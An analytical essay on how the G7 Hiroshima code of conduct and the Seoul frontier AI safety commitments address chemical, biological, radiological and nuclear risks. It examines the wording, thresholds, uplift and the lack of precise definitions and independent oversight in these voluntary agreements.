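# How the G7 Hiroshima code and the Seoul frontier AI commitments describe chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

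## What are these agreements, and what would it take for them to define a weapons risk?

The Hiroshima code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary agreements on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023. Sixteen technology companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has run a questionnaire in which organisations report how they apply the Hiroshima code.

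Governments worry that an AI model might help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The G7 code includes CBRN risks in a list of things developers should test for. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to state the points at which severe risks would become intolerable. To apply either agreement to an actual model, someone must still decide which weapons matter and how much help is too much.

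### Who issued the texts, and for whom

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The group has no founding treaty and cannot make law. Its presidency rotates each year, and Japan held it in 2023. At that year's summit in Hiroshima, the leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme of joint work on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images). That work produced the code and a shorter set of guiding principles.

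The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions, which range from testing models before release to labelling AI-generated content. It is "voluntary guidance" for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, and companies, universities and public bodies may endorse it. The drafters intended it as a temporary measure while governments worked out more lasting rules, and they promised to keep it up to date. In a covering statement, the leaders of the G7 (2023) called on developers to commit to the code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that companies did not sign it the way they had signed some national commitments.

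The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) traces the later addition of monitoring to a G7 request that the OECD find ways to follow the code's voluntary use. The OECD, which has 38 member countries and no power over companies, then created the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of structured questions about the code's eleven actions. The first round drew 25 reports. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It does not verify the substance of the answers. An organisation that commits to the code and reports gets its name and logo on an OECD web page, which the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can lose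 that listing if it stops reporting, ignores a follow-up request, or turns out to have acted differently from what it reported.

The Seoul texts belong to a separate series of meetings. The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and a fifth will take place in June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Each host sets the agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the series still relies on informal governance and an ad hoc secretariat. The series therefore has no established office to follow up with signatories on their commitments.

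Two documents from Seoul are easy to confuse. The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 are the companies' own, and concern what the companies will do. The first sixteen names on the UK government's list include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai in China. Others joined later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which concerns what governments intend to do. No company is party to it. China took part in the discussions but is missing from the list of countries in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, so a Chinese company signed one Seoul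 text and the Chinese government did not sign the other. (A third document, the more general Seoul Declaration, came from the leaders of ten countries and the EU.)

The Seoul commitments provide for no fine, inspection or formal complaint against a company that ignores them, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Companies may also change their approach, so long as they publish the change and their reasons. A company that ignores the commitments risks only embarrassment and whatever pressure customers or governments choose to apply. Much the same is true of a government that does nothing about the ministers' statement.

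Most of the dates below come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The date for the Paris summit comes from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

- July 2023: Several AI companies make voluntary commitments to the US government. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the administration promises to work with allies on an international code of conduct.
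- 30 October 2023: The G7 leaders issue the Hiroshima code.
- 1–2 November 2023: The first AI Safety Summit meets at Bletchley Park.
- 15 March 2024: G7 ministers, meeting in Trento, give the OECD the task of developing monitoring tools.
- 21 May 2024: Companies make the Seoul commitments.
- 22 May 2024: Ministers agree the Seoul Ministerial Statement.
- July to September 2024: Twenty organisations from ten countries try out the OECD questionnaire.
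- 7 February 2025: The OECD opens the reporting framework.
- 10–11 February 2025: The Paris summit meets. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks, their policies for assessing and limiting severe risks, by this date.
- 22 April 2025: The first 17 reports on the Hiroshima code appear, with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the authors.
- February 2026: The fourth summit meets in New Delhi.
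- 28 May 2026: The OECD launches version 2.0 of the framework, which it has simplified with smaller organisations in mind. More than 50 organisations have pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026).

### Weapons, thresholds and uplift

The main obstacles to building a weapon differ considerably across the four CBRN categories. For a nuclear weapon, the obstacle is chiefly the fissile material. Few states can produce it and they guard it closely, so knowledge alone is of little use. A radiological weapon takes much less expertise because it spreads radioactive material of the kind used in hospitals and industry, though it would usually cause more contamination than death. Chemical weapons require ingredients that often have lawful industrial uses, and a mass attack requires large quantities of them. Biological agents can multiply, so an attacker needs less material to start with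 but more laboratory skill.

An AI model supplies knowledge and advice, not materials, so it probably helps most when the main obstacle to making a weapon is a lack of know-how. That may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear ones.

The Seoul signatories use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. This threshold rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2024 is far behind it now. The G7 code refers to "advanced AI systems" but does not specify how advanced a system must be.

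A threshold is a stated point at which a risk or a capability calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer can define one by risk, meaning how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For example, it might refuse to release any model with more than a certain yearly chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack, but such chances are very hard to estimate. Most companies that have written safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as model capabilities, fixed in advance, at which developers deem additional safety measures necessary. One example is the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known agent. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, though a capability is only one of the factors that make an attack more likely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes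 wording any threshold so that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a given model has crossed it.

Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone compared with what they could do without it. A model that repeats instructions a novice could find just as easily in a library gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. A threshold that requires proven uplift would miss some models that a threshold for possible uplift would catch.

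### Soft law, and who does the job of being precise

Soft law is lawyers' term for written international rules that are not legally binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies all but one of the international AI instruments it covers as soft law, including the Hiroshima code and the summit texts. Because the term covers very different instruments, it helps to distinguish them further. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) does this by rating rules on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply it.

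How binding an agreement is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to third parties can vary separately. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to third parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states from both sides of the Cold War set out principles for their relations, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, is binding, but its ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" does not make clear which deals are illegal. Congress left that to the courts, which have clarified it over more than a century of judgments.

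Drafters can leave a text imprecise and give someone else the job of making it precise. Abbott and colleagues contrast a speed limit of 50 miles per hour with the instruction "do not drive recklessly". A legislature sets the speed limit beforehand, whereas a court decides afterwards, on the facts of the case, whether someone drove recklessly. *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that high precision can be a sign of low delegation, since a text that spells everything out leaves little for anyone else to decide.

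It matters a great deal who interprets a vague rule. Few courts or agencies in international relations have the authority to do so, and where they are missing, Abbott and colleagues write, vague norms are mostly interpreted by "the very actors whose conduct they are intended to govern". A law that told drivers to decide for themselves what counts as reckless, and to publish their answer, would leave them to make the rule precise. This would not be delegation in the strict sense, because no third party would interpret the rule.

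There are good reasons to choose soft agreements. Abbott and Snidal write in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that states and firms often prefer them to binding rules, and non-binding declarations sometimes lead to harder agreements later. A precise rule also isn't necessarily strict. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour doesn't slow a driver who would have driven at 50 anyway, but an instruction to "drive slowly" might.

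### Six questions for a definition

A blood-alcohol limit is an example of a finished definition. In most US states it is an offence to drive with 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The law and the research around it answer six questions that a definition of the CBRN risk from AI also has to answer.

| Question | Answer in the blood-alcohol limit | Possible answers for an AI model |
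|---|---|---|
| Which weapons? (For drivers: which substance?) | Alcohol; other drugs come under other rules | All four kinds, or biological weapons only |
| In whose hands? | Most adult drivers; a lower limit applies to drivers of commercial vehicles | A novice, a trained scientist, a state |
| How much help? (For drivers: how much alcohol?) | 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres | Explaining a concept, or guiding someone through the whole task |
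| Compared with what? | A driver who has drunk nothing | A search engine, a textbook, last year's models |
| How much harm? | More added risk of a crash than legislators would accept; no crash need happen | A single death, or thousands |
| Who measures it? | Police and laboratories with approved equipment, and a court if the driver disputes the result | The developer, a government institute, an outside laboratory |

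Two of the answers don't appear in the blood alcohol limit itself. Researchers had compared the crash rates of drinkers with those of sober drivers, and legislators decided how much added danger to accept. Drivers can follow the limit without knowing either. Police use blood alcohol as an easily measured stand-in for danger, much as a capability threshold stands in for the risk of an attack.

The comparison is weaker on evidence. Crashes are common enough to show how the risk rises with each drink. CBRN attacks are rare, so setting a threshold for an AI model depends much more on judgement, especially about the amount of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier AI risk management generally lacks a stable scientific consensus. Companies working separately are therefore unlikely to all reach the same answers.

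The answers don't all have to be in one document. For drink-driving, a statute sets the alcohol limit, public agencies approve the testing equipment, and courts deal with disputed readings. Governments could likewise decide which weapons and which people an AI threshold covers, and let someone else decide how much help from a model would cross it. But if no one sets the point of comparison, for example, two laboratories can run the same experiment on the same model and disagree about whether it gave any uplift at all.

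## What does the Hiroshima code say about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks?

The Hiroshima code mentions weapons in only one of its eleven actions, Action 1, which covers finding, testing for and reducing risks throughout an AI system's life. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk there for developers to consider when they design their tests. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The others are cyberattacks, dangers to health and safety, models that copy themselves, harms to society such as discrimination, threats to democracy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

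The CBRN item is a single 31-word phrase. It lists the four kinds of risk and gives one example, "the ways in which advanced AI systems can lower barriers to entry" for weapons. The example includes barriers facing "non-state actors", people or groups who do not act under the lawful authority of a state.

### What the item commits a developer to

Most sentences in the code use "should" or "are encouraged to". The sentence that introduces the list of risks is firmer, because organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". But this commits them only to attention, so a developer could comply by briefly considering whether its model might help with chemical weapons and deciding that it wouldn't. "As appropriate" also lets the developer judge whether to consider the question at all. That is sensible for a company whose model only generates music, but the same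 wording applies to the maker of a powerful general-purpose model, and the code contains no test to distinguish the two cases.

Under the code, developers should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful output from a model. They should test in secure environments, at several points in a system's life and especially before release, and document what they do. After the list of risks, the code also commits developers to work with others "to assess and adopt mitigation measures to address these risks". A developer that finds a CBRN risk has therefore promised to act on it, but can decide how much risk may remain afterwards.

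"Barriers to entry" is a term from economics for whatever keeps new firms out of a market, such as set-up costs or specialist knowledge. For weapons, the barriers include money, materials, equipment and skill. The word "can" refers to what a system is able to do, so a developer need not wait for an attack, or for proof that anyone has tried one, to consider the risk. The wording sets no minimum for how much a system must "lower" the barriers, so it covers both very small and large effects. A chatbot that explains in general terms how nerve agents affect the body lowers them very slightly, as an encyclopedia does. A model that could guide someone through a failed synthesis would lower them a great deal.

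The phrase "non-state actors" doesn't limit who is covered much either. The word "including" implies that states count too, and non-state actors range from a lone teenager to an organisation with its own scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists among its members. A group like that would want different help from a model than a beginner would, so a developer that tests its model only with beginners could miss that kind of help.

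The item may also cover risks that don't involve weapons, because it introduces the weapons example with "such as" and Action 1 refers to risks "whether accidental or intentional". A literal reading could include a model that gives bad advice to the operator of a chemical plant. But the weapons example is the only guidance on what the G7 had in mind.

### The White House original

The G7 took most of this wording from the voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had made to the White House three months earlier, on 21 July 2023. The White House text lists five topics for red-teaming, and the first five items in the G7 list cover them in the same order. The two cyber items are nearly identical, and both include a remark that hacking capabilities may have "useful defensive applications". The G7 then added the items on democracy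 and chain reactions. The US government had promised in July to work with its allies on an international code, which helps explain the resemblance.

A third version appears in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, the same day the Hiroshima code appeared. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its first example of such a task is helping with CBRN weapons.

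| | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110, 30 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological" | All four kinds | All four kinds |
| People | Nobody in particular | "including for non-state actors" | "non-experts" |
| Amount of help | "lower barriers to entry" | "lower barriers to entry" | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" |
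| Activities | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" |
| Consequence | "significant attention" in testing | Attention "as appropriate" in testing | The model counts as a "dual-use foundation model" |

The G7 code lists more types of weapons than the White House commitments, but its promise is weaker. The White House's "significant attention" is vague but sets a minimum, while the G7's "appropriate attention" lets a developer decide that very little is enough. The difference in scope may explain the change. The White House commitments applied only to new models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and it is hard to imagine a good reason to ignore weapons risks in such models. The G7 code covers a looser category, "advanced AI systems", and universities and public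 bodies were also invited to endorse it.

The missing comma in "design acquisition" is probably a slip. In the American text, "acquisition" is a separate activity, such as buying a toxic agent or its ingredients. Without the comma, the phrase seems to mean getting hold of designs, and the list no longer covers help with buying ingredients. The comma is also missing from a second official copy of the G7 text on a Japanese government website, and the code has other punctuation errors, such as "model weights and, algorithms". The omission makes little difference, because buying ingredients would still count as part of weapons development.

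The executive order is more exact than the code. It specifies "non-experts", which gives a tester some idea of whom to recruit for an experiment, and it requires the help to be substantial, although it does not define that word. A model also meets the order's definition even if the developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability. The code leaves open how to treat safeguards, so one developer could test a model with them off and another with them on, and both would have paid attention to the risk. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

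The code also carries over a weakness from the White House text. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the July commitments do not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. The G7 went slightly further in Action 3, which mentions red-teaming to evaluate a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This implies that a system could fail, but Action 3 does not describe a failing result.

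The companies had promised the White House that they would publish their safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities, as far as they could do so responsibly. That limit is particularly relevant to weapons, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might itself be useful to an attacker. The G7 left the limit out of Action 3, which calls for "details of the evaluations conducted" and red-teaming results. Developers can probably still withhold the riskiest details, since the G7 lists these items only as examples of what a report should include.

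The G7's companion document, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, has the same eleven headings as the code but much less detail under each. It has no list of risks under the first heading and does not mention CBRN weapons.

### "Unreasonable" and "not acceptable"

Two passages near the CBRN item could have set a limit. Under Action 1, testing and mitigation should aim to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The phrase is familiar from negligence law, where courts ask whether a risk was unreasonable given how likely and how serious the harm was and what it would have cost to prevent. Over time, their judgments give the word a fairly settled meaning for common situations. The G7 borrowed the word but did not define it or appoint anyone to rule on what it means for an AI model.

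The other passage is in the introduction to the code and comes closest to a prohibition. Organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse, or pose substantial risks to safety", which the G7 calls "not acceptable". A model that gave a terrorist step-by-step help with making a chemical weapon would surely fall under this. It is less clear whether a developer has facilitated terrorism if a terrorist uses its chatbot to translate a chemistry paper, because the code doesn't specify whether "facilitate" requires intent, knowledge or a certain amount of help. The word "terrorism" also fits poorly with government weapons programmes, which the CBRN item seems to include.

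The Guiding Principles contain both passages in nearly the same words, again without definitions. Elsewhere, the code contains the terms "significant risks" and "systemic risks", with no indication of whether a significant risk is larger or smaller than a substantial one. A developer trying to comply in good faith would have to choose its own meaning for each adjective.

### The six questions

The table applies the six questions for a definition to the whole of the code.

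| Question | Answer in the G7 code |
|---|---|
| Which weapons? | All four kinds, with no list of agents or materials |
| In whose hands? | Anyone's, including non-state actors; no level of skill |
| How much help? | Any lowering of barriers |
| Compared with what? | No answer, though "lower" implies a comparison |
| How much harm? | No answer |
| Who measures it? | The developer, together with independent testers of its choice |

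The code does not say what a new model should be compared with, and this omission probably causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose a company finishes a model that gives good advice on growing dangerous bacteria, and two models already on the market give equally good advice. The new model lowers no barrier compared with those two, but it may lower the barrier considerably compared with a textbook. The company can choose either comparison and still comply with the code. If every company compares its model with the latest rival, each can report no added risk while the help available to an attacker keeps growing.

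The Hiroshima code indicates the scale of harm only in its item on chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". The CBRN item gives no scale, so it covers both a model that helps someone poison one person and a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

The item describes easier access to weapons but doesn't specify which knowledge makes access easier. Vaccine researchers and people who want to use a virus as a weapon both have to grow it, purify it and keep it stable, so a model that explains these techniques lowers a barrier for both. The code therefore provides no way to distinguish ordinary biology from weapons work. Under Action 9, the G7 also wants the same developers to prioritize AI that helps with global health, which gives them a strong reason to make their models good at biology.

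The Hiroshima code acknowledges this overlap for hacking, noting that offensive cyber capabilities can also serve defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". It makes no comparable remark about biology or chemistry, and neither had the White House. Perhaps the drafters thought nobody has a legitimate need for a model that can help build a CBRN weapon. That is a fair view of finished weapons, but developers mostly have to decide whether a model should help with earlier steps, which medicine and industry also use.

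Because the G7's wording describes an effect instead of listing forbidden topics, it covers new agents and methods without amendment. A list of agents would miss a pathogen that nobody has made yet, and a detailed list of dangerous techniques might attract people who want to misuse them. The drawback of the G7's wording is that someone must judge, for each model, whether the help it gives with biology amounts to help with weapons.

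### A living document that has not changed

The G7 called the code "a living document" and promised to review and update it "as necessary". The leaders repeated the promise in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). Neither text sets a date for a first review.

Italy, Canada and France have held the presidency since then, but the G7 has not published a new version of the code, so the comma is still missing from the CBRN item.

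CAIDP's chronology shows what the G7 worked on instead. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, ministers concentrated on monitoring and reviewed the trial of the OECD questionnaire. Under Canada's presidency in 2025, leaders launched a plan to spread the use of AI, and ministers asked the OECD to make companies' reports easier to understand. In Paris on 29 May 2026, G7 ministers praised the revised questionnaire but did not mention any revision of the code. At the Evian summit in June, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, leaders asked officials to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

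The ministers' Paris declaration describes the weapons risk in new terms, as misuse by malicious actors in developing "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". It leaves out nuclear weapons, as the White House had in 2023, and the ministers gave no reason. The chair's statement from an online meeting on 20 October 2026 lists the same three capabilities, according to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The ministers also considered creating a high-level group at that meeting to coordinate their work on frontier AI, but did not decide to do so. Neither statement amends the code, which still covers all four kinds of weapon.

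More detailed common rules may come from outside the G7. On 9 November 2026, six governments, including Canada and France, signed a declaration with companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in areas including "the cyber and CBRN domains". This framework could provide the point of comparison that the code lacks, but the signatories have not built it yet.

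### Vague enough for seven legal systems

Critics have objected more to the code's lack of legal force than to its wording on weapons. In June 2025 CAIDP told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. A binding version of the CBRN item would still need a threshold, or courts would have to work one out.

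Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, address the problem of definition more directly. They support the code but want the G7 to add a common vocabulary and stronger risk management frameworks. They also make the best case for the code's loose wording. The EU has a single binding AI law for all industries, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were leaning in 2024 towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. A general text can fit all of these approaches, and each government can build it into its own law, so companies face fewer conflicting requirements. The G7 allowed for this when it wrote that "different jurisdictions" may apply the actions in their own ways.

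Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that a voluntary code can influence private contracts and even court decisions about liability. If a victim sued a developer, a judge might consult the code and have to decide what an "unreasonable" risk is. The code itself provides no third party to decide this, and a judge would do so only after someone had suffered harm.

Differences between countries' laws are a stronger reason to avoid common rules on privacy or copyright than on weapons. Countries disagree about how much control people should have over their data, and a common rule would have to override some of their laws. How much a model helps a beginner grow a pathogen does not depend on which country the beginner lives in. The G7 could agree on whom to test and what to compare the results with, and still leave enforcement to each member.

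The code's early date is a better excuse for its general wording. The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and issued the code that October, when researchers had little evidence for setting a threshold. The leaders could reasonably start with a general phrase and plan to improve it. Three years later, developers have run many more tests, and some have added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. Yet the G7 has not used its promised reviews to make the phrase more precise.

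## What do the Seoul commitments ask companies to define?

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to manage "severe risks" from their models and to state when these become "intolerable". The commitments do not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or any other weapons. A company that saw no severe weapons risk in its models could therefore write thresholds for cyberattacks alone and still comply.

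The organisers knew about the weapons risk. Seven months earlier, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had suggested that companies test whether their models could help users develop or acquire biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The Seoul text also restates the White House commitments of July 2023 more briefly, and replaces their list of red-teaming topics, which included weapons, with "severe and novel threats".

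Perhaps the organisers wanted wording that would also cover unforeseen dangers. They may also have found it easier to get companies from six countries to agree on a procedure than on a list of dangers. Most companies chose to cover CBRN risks anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published frameworks focus mainly on CBRN risks, hacking and models that act autonomously.

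### Twenty signatories

Eleven of the twenty signatories are American. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed at the summit. The other original signatories were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), just before the Paris summit.

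Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that closely resemble the Seoul text on red-teaming and transparency. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, whereas the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, limits that a model should not cross. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to the Chinese government, which wanted AI to boost economic growth.

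### Setting thresholds

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. The first five cover risk management, the sixth covers accountability, and the last two cover transparency. Each company promised that, by the Paris summit, it would publish a safety framework showing how it meets the commitments.

Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and what misuse they can foresee. Helping someone make a nerve agent is foreseeable misuse. Companies should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of outside tests, for example by independent evaluators or their home governments.

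Each company's main task, under Paragraph II, is to define the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless "adequately mitigated". The company must then check whether a model has crossed those thresholds and monitor how close the model is to them. The text does not define "severe", "intolerable" or "adequately".

Other industries show what a definition of intolerable risk might look like. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the British nuclear industry, where a plant's risk is unacceptable if the plant exposes a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. Below one in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable".

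The Seoul signatories had no such figures to start from. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* found no common definition of intolerable AI risks, and its own definition includes threats to public safety, inequality and unwelcome changes in social norms. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, is much narrower. It describes safety frameworks as most useful for severe, large-scale harms that could happen suddenly or irreversibly and that AI makes more likely than existing tools do. Both descriptions cover a biological attack, but the Forum's leaves out a gradual rise in inequality.

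*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) links the idea of intolerable risk to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the view that some risks should be prohibited instead of managed. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" makes the Seoul thresholds quite different from such a ban. A company may build and sell a model that could explain how to make sarin if the company judges its safeguards good enough.

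### Five conditions on a threshold

Paragraph II places four conditions on the thresholds, and a footnote adds another. All five use "should", while the instruction to set thresholds uses "will".

Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". A company decides whom it trusts, and it can ask for advice and then reject it. Its home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so an American company need not consult the governments of other countries where people use its models. The United Kingdom helped to organise the commitments but is not any signatory's home government, because the London laboratory Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

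The organisers had not settled who should choose the thresholds. Before a conference in November 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) invited companies and researchers to write about "Who should set thresholds and why?" (AISI, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*). *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarised current thinking on how to write a framework, but it came out only days before the deadline.

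The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined. This is the closest the commitments come to naming CBRN weapons, because nearly all governments have joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. A company could hardly set a threshold that openly allows help with weapons its own government has renounced. The condition gives little further guidance on where to set thresholds, since the treaties don't define how much chatbot advice is unacceptable.

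A company should explain how it decided on its thresholds. This doesn't limit where it sets them, but it makes an arbitrary choice harder to defend. A company that set a threshold only for help to trained scientists, for example, should explain why it was less worried about beginners.

The request for "specific examples" of intolerable situations probably limits a company's freedom most, because it is hard to give an example without answering several of the six questions. Suppose a company describes a model that guides a biology student through growing and releasing a virus that kills thousands of people. The example specifies a type of weapon, a person, an amount of help and a scale of harm. But readers still would not know whether the company tolerates a model that helps the same student with half the steps, or one that enables an attack that kills fifty people.

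The footnote adds that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This rules out a threshold such as "unacceptable danger", which nobody could test. The footnote does not specify who should be able to assess this. In 2023 the UK government had suggested a higher standard, that thresholds should be specific, testable observations on which several observers with the same information would agree. A threshold that only the company's own staff can apply would meet the Seoul footnote but not the UK standard. The UK government also doubted that predefined tests could reliably detect every risk, which may be why the Seoul wording is looser.

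The same footnote lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use a model, or other factors. One company might refuse to release a model that raises the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. Another might limit which laboratory procedures its model can explain. Both would comply, but nobody could easily tell which threshold is stricter.

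### The promise not to deploy

Under paragraph III, companies explain which safeguards will keep risks within their thresholds. They might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or protect its unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Several signatories, including Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute, have published the weights of some of their models. Anyone who downloads these weights can try to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. The commitments have no separate rule for such releases, so a company must account for them when it sets a threshold or judges the remaining risk.

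Paragraph IV covers a model that reaches a threshold. The company may continue to develop and release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

This promise is the firmest in the text, with no "should" or "as appropriate". In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said other regulation would have to accompany it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls it a strong commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. That seems too generous, because the company chooses the threshold, tests the model and decides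 whether the safeguards are sufficient, and commercial pressure can affect all three. A company could keep the promise without ever holding back a model if it set the threshold high enough.

Capability thresholds are also hard to reconcile with paragraph IV. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a beginner through making a known nerve agent, and its new model has that ability. The company adds a filter that blocks such conversations. The filter lowers the risk, but the model is as capable as before, so it remains above the threshold. Read literally, paragraph IV would prevent the company from releasing the model, however good the filter was.

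According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically use a capability threshold to decide when a model needs more scrutiny and stronger safeguards, and a separate release threshold to decide whether the model is safe enough with those safeguards in place. The Seoul text does not distinguish between the two. A company could therefore define the capability in detail but describe the release threshold, which determines what reaches the public, only as "sufficiently low risk".

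The promise not to develop a dangerous model is harder to keep than the promise not to release one, because nobody can fully test a model that doesn't exist yet. A company would have to look for warning signs in smaller or earlier models and pause training if a model neared a threshold. The UK government had suggested both in 2023. But the Seoul text requires assessments before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company that tests only finished models could break its promise before it discovers the danger.

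The commitments also don't explicitly mention withdrawing a model that turns out, after release, to be more dangerous. The British document had advised companies to prepare for this, for instance by warning customers that they might lose some access.

Paragraph V commits companies to keep investing in this work and to consider new standards and research. If a respected body published a common CBRN threshold, the signatories would have to consider it but would not have to adopt it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had yet published an authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds for severe AI risks.

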